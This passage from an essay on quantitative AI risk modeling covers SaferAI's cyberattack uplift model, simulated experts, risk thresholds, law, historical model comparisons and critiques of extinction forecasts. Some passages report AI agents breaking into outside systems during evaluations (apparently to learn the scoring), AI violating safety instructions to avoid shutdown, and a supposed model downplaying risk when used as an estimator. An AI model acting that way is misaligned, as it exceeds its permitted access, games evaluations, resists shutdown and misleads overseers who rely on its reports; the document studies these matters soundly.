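Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out SaferAI's method in six steps. The modelers choose scenarios, break each one into factors, and estimate every factor for a world in which criminals get no real help from AI. They then choose tests that indicate what AI systems can do, ask experts how each factor would change as scores rise, and combine the answers. Each scenario has four kinds of factor:

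expected yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

An attack succeeds only if every necessary step does, so its chance of success is the product of each step's probability, given that the earlier steps succeeded. Rasmussen's team estimated the risk of reactor accidents the same way, as Carlsmith did for AI takeover. Unlike Carlsmith, SaferAI could take some of its starting values from records.

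The tests are Cybench, a set of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and BountyBench, a set of 40 real software flaws for which companies had offered rewards. SaferAI ranks the tasks in each test by difficulty and picks about five of them. For each one, experts assume it is the hardest task an AI system can reliably solve, then estimate how likely a criminal group with full access to that system is to complete a given step.

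SaferAI links all the factors in its model in a Bayesian network. The test scores come first, and arrows run from them to the other factors. When a user enters a higher score, all the factors that depend on it change together.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose that 200 criminal groups each attempt 50 attacks a year. An attack has three steps, with success rates of 40, 50 and 50 percent, so one attempt in ten succeeds. If each success costs the victim $200,000, the yearly damage is $200 million. The groups then get an AI system that can solve the third-hardest of the five chosen tasks, and experts estimate the effects:

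| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 200 | 240 | 1.2 |
| Attempts per attacker | 50 | 60 | 1.2 |
| Chance of success | 10% | 15% | 1.5 |
| Damage per success | $200,000 | $220,000 | 1.1 |
| Yearly damage | $200 million | $475 million | 2.4 |

The total more than doubles, although no single factor rises by more than half. This increase is the uplift from AI. Because the factors multiply, SaferAI uses a logarithmic scale to calculate each factor's share of the uplift. Here the chance of success accounts for 47 percent, the number of attackers and the number of attempts for 21 percent each, and damage per success for 11 percent. A defender with a limited budget might therefore concentrate on making attacks fail.

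The modeler may not know which AI system the criminals have. If there is a 60 percent chance that they have this one and a 40 percent chance that they have a better one that would raise the damage to $1 billion, the expected damage is $685 million.

Experts also give a lowest and a highest plausible value for each factor, and say how confident they are that the truth lies in between. SaferAI fits a curve to these answers and runs a Monte Carlo simulation. For quantities with no natural upper limit, such as the number of attackers, the curve has this average:

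average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

Suppose an expert thinks the most likely number of groups is 240, but that it could be as low as 200 or as high as 600. If we treat those bounds as absolute limits, the average is 293, which is higher than the best guess because the range extends much further above it than below.

### Nine scenarios and nine experts

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to nine scenarios. These range from phishing by amateurs, through data theft and ransomware (locking or stealing a victim's data and demanding payment), to sabotage of infrastructure and espionage by the most capable states.

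SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, and nine agreed to take part. They worked on only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. SaferAI still asked each of them for about 50 estimates, with ranges and reasons, in two rounds separated by a discussion led by superforecasters. For the other eight scenarios, SaferAI used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to simulate five experts with different backgrounds. One human specialist then checked the simulated estimates for implausible values.

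In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated damage was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than with no AI, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. The estimates rose again for a future AI system able to solve every task in both tests. None of the four factors explained most of the uplift across the scenarios, and neither skilled nor unskilled attackers consistently benefited more from AI.

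The count of seven out of nine is weak evidence about cybercrime as a whole, because SaferAI chose only scenarios in which it expected AI to make a noticeable difference. It picked them from hundreds of possible combinations of attackers, targets and methods. SaferAI assumed that attackers have unrestricted access to the AI system and that defenders do not add new defenses in response. Both assumptions raise the estimates. The starting values are also uncertain, because victims often hide attacks and criminals rarely publicize their failures.

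In the two exceptions, espionage and ransomware against large companies, the estimated damage fell. The simulated experts reasoned that the AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. But Murray and colleagues noticed that part of the fall came from how the simulated experts expressed uncertainty, often giving narrower and more symmetric ranges than the starting estimates had. In the example above, suppose a simulated expert thinks that AI raises the most likely number of groups from 240 to 250, with a range of 200 to 300. The average then falls from 293 to 250, a drop of 15 percent, even though the expert thinks AI attracts more criminals.

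There was already some evidence against the espionage result. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes a spying campaign, reported by Anthropic in November 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had AI do 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. These spies evidently found the tools useful, though one campaign doesn't show that espionage now does more damage. The paper's other case fits the model better. Earlier in 2025, a criminal with limited technical skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organizations in a month.

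Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact figures for now, but they consider the results useful for comparisons, such as deciding which defenses to improve first. Such comparisons are reasonable within the scenario that human experts estimated, but riskier between scenarios, because a quirk in how the simulated experts gave their ranges may have turned an increase into a decrease.

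### People against simulated experts

SaferAI also gave the ransomware scenario to its simulated experts to compare them with the nine people. The two groups gave similar probabilities for individual steps, with the simulated estimates within 6 percent of the human ones on average and never more than 15 percent away. The simulated estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by up to 70 percent. The two groups' estimates of the increase in total damage could differ by more than a factor of ten.

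Moderate disagreements become so large because the estimates are multiplied together. If the simulated experts' estimates of attackers, attempts and damage per success are each half the human estimates, their total is one-eighth as large. If all three are 70 percent lower, the total is about one thirty-seventh as large.

The human estimates are not a reliable standard either. One specialist apparently overlooked the starting estimate and gave a value three times lower, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The simulated experts sometimes predicted less uplift from an AI system that could solve a harder task, even though they had been told it could solve all the easier ones too. They were also more confident than the human experts, especially about very capable AI, where confidence is least justified.

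SaferAI tested whether a human reviewer would catch bad starting values. Murray and colleagues gave one cybersecurity specialist twelve probabilities. They had falsified three of them, along with the reasons given for them, and he objected to all three. This is encouraging, but it involved only one person, and he could draw on experience of real attacks. Nobody has such experience with AI systems that don't yet exist.

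*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, September 2026), which is based on a workshop with 22 experts, warns of a more basic problem, the circularity of using AI systems to estimate the danger of AI systems. SaferAI's study is a clear case, because Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the experts and its own Cybench score helped define the current level of AI. Claude's low estimates could reflect caution, since some human experts are just as conservative. But a more capable system that understood the purpose of the exercise might have reasons to play down the risk, and the modeler would have trouble telling this from caution.

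The case for simulated experts is that a single scenario can take human specialists up to a month of part-time work, and few people know both AI and cybercrime well. Workshop participants wanted simulated experts tested further rather than banned, and suggested combining them with human oversight.

### Thresholds and bands instead of dollars

SaferAI estimates damage in dollars, but a company deciding whether to release an AI system also needs to know how much risk is too much. Most companies' rules describe this limit with words such as "meaningful" or "significant" without defining them. Among the exceptions, the AI company Magic set its threshold at a tenfold cut in the cost of certain attacks, and OpenAI once proposed a doubling of attackers' productivity but later removed the figure.

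In their paper on thresholds, Jackson and colleagues propose a Bayesian network whose final variable has states such as "Low", "Medium", "High" and "Intolerable". The network would calculate a probability for each state from inputs including AI abilities, attackers' behavior, defenses and how companies deploy their systems. A company could promise, for instance, to delay a release if the probability of "Intolerable" exceeded 5 percent.

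Analysts can also update a network of this kind when new evidence arrives. Suppose it assigns a 10 percent probability to AI systems being able to run most of an attack without people. A security company then reports an incident that is eight times as likely if they can as if they can't. The odds rise from 1:9 to 8:9, or a probability of 47 percent, and the software updates every variable that depends on this one. An analyst can also work backward from "Intolerable" to find which developments would most likely lead to that outcome. SaferAI built its network to calculate total damage and can't use it for arbitrary questions of this sort.

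The extra flexibility requires many more numbers. If the final variable depends on five others with three possible states each, the modeler needs a set of probabilities for each of the 243 combinations of those states. Standard Bayesian networks also cannot contain loops, so they have trouble representing a contest in which defenders respond to attackers and attackers then change their methods in turn.

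When data are missing, somebody has to make up a variable's distribution, just as they would a single estimate, which is a problem Pindyck complained about in climate economics. Jackson and colleagues are therefore too optimistic when they claim that giving a distribution for each variable prevents false precision. They are more careful about the threshold itself, and say that society has to decide which risks are intolerable because this can't be determined statistically.

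Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, avoid exact probabilities. They ask assessors to place each risk in broad bands of likelihood and severity, spanning orders of magnitude, and to record the evidence and assumptions behind each choice. A software workbook then gathers the results into a report card. Murray and colleagues summarize the formula they suggest for likelihood:

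P(harm) = P(ability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

Multiplying invented values of 50, 10 and 1 percent gives one in 2,000. If one band runs from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, raising the last value from 1 to 1.5 percent does not change the report card. Bands that wide suit risks that nobody can estimate closely. But they would usually not show a doubling of ransomware damage, which matters a great deal to the victims. They also would not have settled SaferAI's disagreement, because estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten fall into different bands.

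Wisakanto and colleagues differ most from SaferAI in how they look for dangers. Assessors go systematically through an AI system's abilities, its knowledge, what it has access to and the parts of society it could affect, rather than starting from known crimes. This makes them more likely to find an unfamiliar danger, but they may end up with more scenarios than anyone can quantify.

### Correlated factors and missing scenarios

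People from all three projects helped write the workshop paper, so it is not an outside review, but it openly discusses weaknesses the projects share. One is that most models treat their parameters as independent, although an AI system that is good at one step of an attack is probably good at others too. A model with five parameters has ten pairs that might be related, and a model with ten parameters has 45.

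SaferAI's shared test scores capture some of these links. But its network has no direct link between the chance of success and the number of attackers, although easy crimes should attract more criminals. Suppose the chance of success is equally likely to be 5 or 15 percent, and the number of attackers 100 or 300. If each attacker tries once, the average is 20 successful attacks when the two are independent and 25 when the high values always occur together. Adding the link requires estimating its strength, and Jackson and colleagues warn that this new uncertainty can outweigh the benefit.

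Missing scenarios are harder to fix. Workshop participants thought that many current methods in effect give lower bounds, since they cover only part of what could go wrong. A lower bound can still justify action if the total for the known scenarios already exceeds a limit, because adding scenarios can only raise it. But a total below the limit doesn't show that an AI system is safe, which is usually what a developer wants to show.

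The participants also expected the field to need several models. Two models might give very different estimates of yearly damage but still rank the same defense first, so a decision maker could act without knowing which estimate is right. Jackson and colleagues suggest averaging models as weather forecasters do, with more weight for those that have predicted well. But weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, while AI risk models have almost no track record to base weights on. Giving every model equal weight would repeat the mistake climate scientists made with "model democracy", because models built from the same tests and the same few experts are not independent.

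Reusable parts are a more practical goal. SaferAI described attacks using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' behavior under 14 broad aims. Another team could use the same categories and compare its estimates with SaferAI's step by step. According to the workshop paper, no equivalent catalogue exists for chemical or biological weapons, manipulation or loss of control, so the cyber models are probably the easiest to build this way.

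### Whether the predictions can be tested

AI systems improved quickly on the two tests while SaferAI was working. GPT-4o solved 12.5 percent of the Cybench tasks in 2024, Claude 3.7 Sonnet about 20 percent in early 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between 55 and 60 percent that autumn. On BountyBench, the best score SaferAI used was 12.5 percent. Its estimates for "current" AI therefore describe systems more than a year old. For the factors tied to Cybench, its estimates for an AI system that solves every task probably fit better by December 2026. The model can't estimate the effect of improvements beyond that point, because a system that barely solves the hardest task gets the same score as one far more capable.

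Murray and colleagues argue that if a model predicts a tenfold rise in damage and no rise shows up in total yearly losses, that is strong evidence against the model. A rise in losses would not be strong evidence for the model, because nobody could say how much of the increase to attribute to AI. Ransom payments and victims' costs can swing widely from one year to the next, as Murray and colleagues note, and AI systems keep changing at the same time.

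Databases of software flaws usually don't record whether AI played a role in an attack. Better records would help only partly, because as criminals adopt AI for routine work, there will be no new data on crime without AI, and modelers will lack a current baseline.

More specific predictions are easier to test. One of SaferAI's models predicts that once AI systems can solve all of BountyBench, the number of ransomware attacks per criminal group will rise substantially, enough for security companies to notice. Modelers can also register predictions before controlled trials in which people attempt security tasks with and without AI. Jackson and colleagues recommend such trials for checking individual parts of a model. Confirming one step would not validate the model's total estimate, but if a prediction clearly failed, modelers would know which estimate to change.

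Break-ins by AI agents in 2026 have provided a new kind of incident data. In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a security evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and concluded that the agents' main motive was apparently to learn how the evaluation was scored. Anthropic, Meta and Google have also confirmed that their systems entered outside companies' computers during tests. The nine scenarios don't cover such break-ins, because SaferAI's equation starts with the number of criminals and no criminals were involved.

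SaferAI considered attacks by AI agents acting on their own, but expected such novel cases to be a small part of the risk over the following twelve months. That may still be right if the risk is measured in dollars. But the first such break-in came to light within eight months, so modelers now have reason to add a scenario without a human attacker.

### What the law asks for

Lawmakers have begun to require risk assessments without saying how to do them. Companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to estimating and modeling "systemic" risks, which include cyberattacks, biological weapons, manipulation and loss of control. They must use "state of the art" methods, but the Code does not define the phrase, and Jackson and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on what the state of the art is. One company could submit dollar estimates, another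 a probability of "Intolerable" and a third a report card of bands, and a regulator would have no way to compare them.

California's SB 53 is more specific about the size of the harm. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. Developers of the most advanced AI systems must define and assess thresholds for such risks and publish their assessments and safeguards, but the law lets them choose the method and sets no maximum probability. By contrast, American aviation rules require that a failure that would prevent a plane from flying and landing safely occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about once in 114,000 years of continuous flight.

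New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to adopt and disclose safety frameworks for severe harms, such as automated crime or AI-assisted biological weapons, and to report critical safety incidents. Those reports could eventually give modelers some of the data they lack. Like the other two, the act does not specify which risk model developers should use.

Some workshop participants wanted developers to build the basic risk models and independent evaluators to challenge them, with no organization auditing a model it had helped to build. SaferAI argues for publishing detailed estimates so that experts can find where they disagree. Many at the workshop preferred to share general findings widely but restrict detailed scenarios and parameters to trusted technical bodies, since a precise account of how AI helps attackers might itself be useful to attackers. They also suggested legal protection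 for developers who disclose a danger in good faith before they have a defense against it, because without that protection a company's safest legal course is to say nothing.

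## How the cases compare on persuasion, composability and false precision

People could check some of the nine models far better than others, but the best-checked models were not always the ones that changed policy.

| Case | Mechanism known? | Parts testable? | Whole checked against outcomes? | Policy it changed | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignition of the atmosphere | Yes | Yes | Yes, by later nuclear tests | None known | Missed carbon-14 |
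| Reactor accidents | Mostly | Yes | Roughly, over 20,000 reactor-years | Safety goals and risk-informed regulation | Understated shared causes and its own uncertainty |
| Nuclear winter | In outline | Some | No | Research and hearings; no proven effect on arsenals | A warhead threshold too precise for the model |
| IPCC climate models | Yes, for global temperature | Yes | Yes, for global temperature | Net-zero laws | Hot models; heavy reliance on carbon removal |
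| Cost-benefit climate models | Partly | Some | Temperature right, output badly wrong | American rules that priced carbon | A guess about extreme damage |
| Carlsmith's probability tree | Disputed | Few so far | No | None known | Missing routes; reviewers millions of times apart |
| AI 2027 timeline model | Partly | Yes | Not yet | None known | Coding error; arbitrary curve |
| Economic models of AI | Growth yes, disaster no | Some | No | None known | Assumed the risk or left it out |
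| AI-enabled cyberattacks | Mostly | Yes | Not yet | None known | No scenario without a human attacker |

Modelers understood the mechanism best for ignition, reactors and global temperature, and their results have mostly matched what happened. In the other six cases, nobody has been able to check the outcome that matters most. For several of these cases, the only full test would be a nuclear war or an AI takeover.

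### What moved policy

Numbers changed rules mainly where a law or an agency already needed a number. After a court ruling, American regulators had to put some value on carbon emissions, and they took it from DICE and competing models. British ministers had a legal target to revise, and they took the date from the IPCC's pathways. The NRC had to judge plant changes and faulty equipment. Conversely, the social cost of carbon lost its force when Trump's officials told agencies to stop pricing emissions, even though the research behind it had improved.

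Nuclear winter and AI 2027 reached far more people, the first with the image of a frozen planet and the second with a story about rogue AI systems. No pending decision depended on either. Sagan tried to connect nuclear winter to a decision with his warhead threshold.

The researcher Erica Thompson, who wrote *Escape from Model Land*, told the journalist David Roberts in *On the abuse (and proper use) of climate models* that a model helps people build a "conviction narrative". This is a story that gives them the confidence to act and to explain the action to others. She thinks a forecast can do this even if it has no predictive power. In her view, astrology has lasted partly because it makes people think through good and bad futures in an orderly way. But astrologers with their own agendas also gave kings terrible advice.

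The nine cases fit her view that persuasion and accuracy are separate qualities. The ignition calculation was right, but few people knew about it. Regulators neglected the Reactor Safety Study's sound ranking of accidents until Three Mile Island. Central banks adopted an estimate of climate damage that economists later retracted. Accuracy may matter more for how long a model stays influential. Reactor risk assessment and climate physics have both held up under decades of scrutiny from critics, though two examples are weak evidence for a general rule.

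### Two international reports on AI

The IPCC's pathways had extra influence because governments had approved the summary line by line. Two newer bodies assess AI for governments. One grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park and has now published the second edition of its report, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), with guidance from more than 100 experts. The UN General Assembly created the other, a 40-member panel, in 2025. According to the United Nations, the panel's members serve in a personal capacity. They published their first findings in July 2026 in the *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (United Nations, 2026).

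Bengio and colleagues do use quantitative work from elsewhere. For the 2026 edition, they drew on OECD scenarios and on forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament on extinction risks. They list probabilistic risk assessment among dozens of methods for managing AI risk, including audits, red-teaming (hiring attackers to look for weaknesses) and incident reports. Malcolm Murray of SaferAI, who helped build the cyber model, was one of their chapter leads.

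The UN panel has a mandate to document where scientists agree and disagree, without prescribing policy. In its executive summary, the panel warns that the gap between AI abilities and methods for managing risk "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but does not estimate their probability or size. It describes the institutions that could provide independent risk assessments as "embryonic".

The IPCC doesn't run models either, but it can draw on many comparable results, while the AI bodies currently have few. Touzet and colleagues surveyed the field in 2025 and found it fragmented into capability tests, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough) and partial quantitative studies.

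Both AI bodies give their writers full discretion over the text, which avoids the kind of deadlock that has held up the IPCC's seventh assessment. It also means that no government has committed itself to the findings, though the UN panel's next annual report will inform a meeting of governments in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec institute that Bengio founded.

Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues described liked the idea of a central body that compares independently built risk models. But they warned that commercial and geopolitical interests would push it toward low estimates, as they believed governments had done to the IPCC. They also thought the IPCC had tended to understate the pace of climate change, but the old projections of global temperature don't show that bias. The worry about AI is still reasonable, because the companies with the best data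 also sell the product.

The two AI reports are less independent than they look. Both describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments must either act before they have enough evidence or wait for it, when it may be too late. Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other, and at least two other scientists, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, worked on both.

### When joining parts helps

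Modelers can safely join separately built parts when each part's output includes everything the next part needs. A crop model needs temperature, rainfall and sunlight. Given those, its results don't depend on whether the soot came from Karachi or Moscow. That is why the Los Alamos team could replace the fire component of a nuclear winter model and keep everything else.

Carlsmith's tree passes much less from one step to the next, only that the earlier premise has come true. But people's chance of regaining control after an AI disaster depends on how fast the technology is moving, how many developers have unsafe systems and how many warnings came first. The tree leaves out anything that affects two steps at once, as reactor analysts did when they treated linked failures as independent.

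Feedback causes a different problem. Suppose AI tools make AI research 10 percent more productive, the research improves the tools, and each round of improvement is *f* times as large as the one before:

total gain = 10 × (1 + f + f² + …) = 10 ÷ (1 − f) percent

If *f* is 0.8, the total gain is 50 percent. If *f* is 0.9, it is 100 percent, and if *f* is 1 or more, it has no limit. A model that stops after the second round gives 18 percent for 0.8 and 19 percent for 0.9, so its author would conclude that the exact value of *f* hardly matters.

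Jackson and colleagues point out that most current AI risk models are snapshots of one attack against one set of defenses. Modelers could build in defenders' reactions, or simulate many attackers and defenders individually, but either approach adds parameters that nobody has measured. It is easier to keep the model simple and revise it after an important change, such as the release of a much more capable system. This works only if someone keeps a list of the model's assumptions and the evidence for each.

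Dangers that analysts study separately can also combine. *Beyond Simple Existential Risk*, the script of a conference talk, objects to ranking hazards one by one and gives the example of a pandemic that shuts down transport while climate change is already hurting harvests. Suppose a pandemic and a food crisis each have a 10 percent chance of happening this century, and civilization would survive either one but not both. A list of separate risks would put the chance of collapse at zero. The chance is actually 1 percent if the two are independent, and 5 percent if a pandemic raises the chance of a food crisis to 50 percent. The objection is sound, but the speaker then treats the world as too complex to forecast, which leaves little basis for choosing what to work on first. Even a crude estimate of how strongly two dangers interact would help more with that choice.

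The hardest problem is that people react to forecasts. Thompson's example is a central bank that predicts a deep recession and causes it by destroying confidence. A worst-case pandemic model has the opposite effect, because people who believe it take precautions that prevent the worst case. If nations avoid an AI catastrophe after alarming forecasts, that outcome alone won't show whether the forecasts were wrong.

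A probability of catastrophe means little unless the forecaster states what they assume people will do. A reader commenting on an essay against such forecasts gave the example of asteroids. If astronomers were certain to deflect any asteroid heading for Earth, the risk of extinction from asteroids would be about zero, but only because of the astronomers. Climate modelers deal with this by projecting emissions with and without new policies. The commenter saw no clean baseline for AI, because even without new policies companies make their systems more controllable to sell them. That is too pessimistic. A forecaster can estimate the risk under current rules and again with a specific new rule, and legislators need to know the difference between the two estimates.

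### The case against extinction probabilities

*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) is the best-known attack on putting numbers to the risk. It argues that governments should not act on such figures, because a state must justify restricting people's freedom, and a probability cannot serve as a justification unless the forecaster can explain where it came from.

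Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, but there are no similar cases for AI extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor think the usual substitutes, such as animal extinctions or the industrial revolution, are no guide to whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that extrapolating the trend in deaths caused by AI would probably give a very low risk of extinction, but that estimate would reflect today's technology rather than the systems people fear.

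Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and have a theory that lets them extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, because an asteroid is a purely physical system. No one has a comparable theory of technical progress and government.

That leaves personal judgment, which varies widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters gave figures too close to zero to see on the chart. Few of the written explanations contained a quantitative model.

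Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a track record can't show whose forecasts of rare events to trust. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1 percent. If the two answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show reliably that the first is better under the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. It would take about a trillion under the Brier score, which squares the errors.

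These totals depend heavily on the setup. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough under the logarithmic score. If every question also concerned an event with a true probability below 1 percent, about 1,000 would be enough, because roughly five of the events would happen and the cautious forecaster would have predicted ten. Someone could run that contest, but skill at predicting rare floods or coups may not carry over to AI, so the lack of similar cases is a much stronger argument than the one about scoring.

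Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high, because people who expect AI to change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the logarithmic score encourages uncertain forecasters to choose the high end of their range, because anyone who assigns zero to an event that then happens can never recover. This last point is weak because, as they concede in a footnote, the score rewards reporting the average of the range, which is the right figure for someone deciding how much to spend on prevention.

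Narayanan and Kapoor's best example shows how officials interpret the numbers. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because she put the chance of doom at only 15 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that about a thousand times too high for an optimist. If officials take only a vague feeling from numbers that experts based on vague fears, quantifying those fears has only given them more authority.

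### Decisions imply probabilities anyway

Defenders of forecasting reply that a government can't avoid acting on some probability. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. American regulators value a life at $10 million, so the deaths of 340 million Americans would be a loss of $3.4 quadrillion. The rule is therefore worth its cost if the risk is above about one in 34,000. A government that rejects the rule as too expensive is acting as though the risk were lower, even if no official has written down a figure.

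This is correct, but the calculation only shows the assumptions behind a decision and doesn't justify them. The threshold is also so low that almost any guess exceeds it. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of an infinite reward is reason enough to believe in God. With billions of lives at stake, a 1 percent guess could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether.

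But Narayanan and Kapoor use probabilities too. They write that restricting AI development is "likely to increase x-risk", which compares the risk with and without restrictions. Another commenter asked how they could know this if forecasts are so unreliable. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that fit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk is negligible. The same commenter replied that policies should also help if the risk is high. Putting the burden of proof on people who want restrictions is a defensible political principle, but it doesn't affect how dangerous AI is.

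Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that forecasters have little evidence that could change their minds is also weaker than it was. The UN panel describes laboratory tests in which AI systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and skeptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate had said that power-seeking by AI systems would change their views. Narayanan and Kapoor have always accepted forecasts of nearer events, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on those. They are right that no official should base a ban on an overall estimate alone, but their argument is much weaker against a model whose steps people can test.

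### Better questions to ask of a model

One remedy is to ask experts for more than a probability. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, describes a die with a star on one side, nothing on two others, and three sides hidden. Someone going by the visible sides might put the chance of a star at one in three. But the evidence guarantees a chance of only one in six, and it allows a chance as high as four in six. Lohn calls the first figure "belief" and the second "plausibility", and the gap between them measures ignorance.

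An expert who puts the probability of catastrophe at 25 percent may have strong evidence, a quarter of it in favor of catastrophe, or almost no evidence, split in the same proportion. Lohn would distinguish these cases by also asking how strong the evidence is on each side. The answers affect the result of combining experts' opinions. Suppose two independent experts are 15 and 20 percent certain of catastrophe. If the rest is ignorance, their combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 percent. If the rest is evidence against catastrophe, their combined belief is 3 or 4 percent, depending on the formula.

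Lohn admits that the formulas sometimes give paradoxical results and that experts have less practice with belief than with probability. The extra questions are more useful than the arithmetic. They serve roughly the same purpose as the IPCC's practice of reporting confidence separately from likelihood.

Andrea Saltelli, a specialist in testing models, and his colleagues proposed broader rules in a 2020 manifesto in *Nature*. Modelers should vary all their uncertain assumptions together, avoid complexity that the evidence can't support, disclose the interests and values behind the model, consider what harm a number might cause, and admit what they don't know. As a cautionary example, they cite the assessment of a planned nuclear waste store at Yucca Mountain in Nevada. It combined 286 smaller models to predict safety for a million years, although one crucial input, the time water takes to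 seep down to the waste, was uncertain by a factor of 1,000. Participants in the AI workshop also doubted detailed models built on sparse data. Saltelli's rules would have exposed most of the parameter problems in the nine cases, but varying a model's assumptions doesn't reveal what the model leaves out, such as a lithium reaction or a second route to disaster.

Thompson's advice deals with structure more directly. She first asks what a model is for, an idea she credits to the philosopher Wendy Parker. A photograph is a good model of someone's face but tells you nothing useful about their politics. The Reactor Safety Study was good enough to rank accidents but not to certify that reactors were safe. Jackson and colleagues add that a regulator enforcing a limit on AI risk may need cautious upper estimates.

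Thompson also distrusts agreement between similar models. As a doctoral student, she found that climate models variously predicted that North Atlantic storms would move north, move south, strengthen or weaken, with margins of error that didn't overlap. She told Roberts to ask whether any plausible model could give a different answer. The need for net-zero emissions passes this test because both simple physics and elaborate energy models lead to it, but the probability of an AI takeover fails it badly, as the reviews of Carlsmith's argument showed.

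Much depends on what counts as "plausible", as Thompson acknowledges, and on who decides. She would include modelers from outside the usual elite institutions, and she rates near-future climate fiction almost as highly as mathematical models because it can explore how people would live and react. The reception of AI 2027 gives some support to her view, but also some reason for caution.

### Policies that hold up across models

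If plausible models give conflicting results, a government can look for a policy that works tolerably well under all of them. Planners call this decision-making under deep uncertainty, where "deep" means that experts don't know, or can't agree on, the right model or its probabilities. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed many of the methods.

Suppose a catastrophe would cost 1,000 units, and three models put its probability at 0.1, 2 and 20 percent. A government can do nothing. It can require independent testing and incident reports, which cost 3 units and halve the risk. Or it can halt development, which costs 60 units and removes nine-tenths of the risk. The expected total costs are:

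| Risk according to the model | Do nothing | Testing and reports | Halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 3.5 | 60.1 |
| 2% | 20 | 13 | 62 |
| 20% | 200 | 103 | 80 |
| Largest regret | 120 | 23 | 59.1 |

Regret is a policy's cost minus the lowest cost in the same row. Testing is the best policy only under the middle model, but its regret is small under every model, so a government could adopt it without deciding which model is right.

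The method still needs numbers, and changing them can reverse the result. If testing and reports removed only a tenth of the risk, their largest regret would be 103 and a halt would become the safer choice. The halt's advantage disappears if nobody considers the 20 percent model plausible, so the planner still faces Thompson's problem of deciding which models are plausible.

But part of the argument has moved from the probability of extinction, which nobody can measure, to questions that researchers can study, such as whether audits catch dangerous abilities or whether safeguards stop attackers. Bengio and colleagues found that evidence on how well such measures work in practice is still limited, partly because companies report too few incidents. Mandatory incident reports would therefore help to show whether the other measures work, as well as reducing risk a little.
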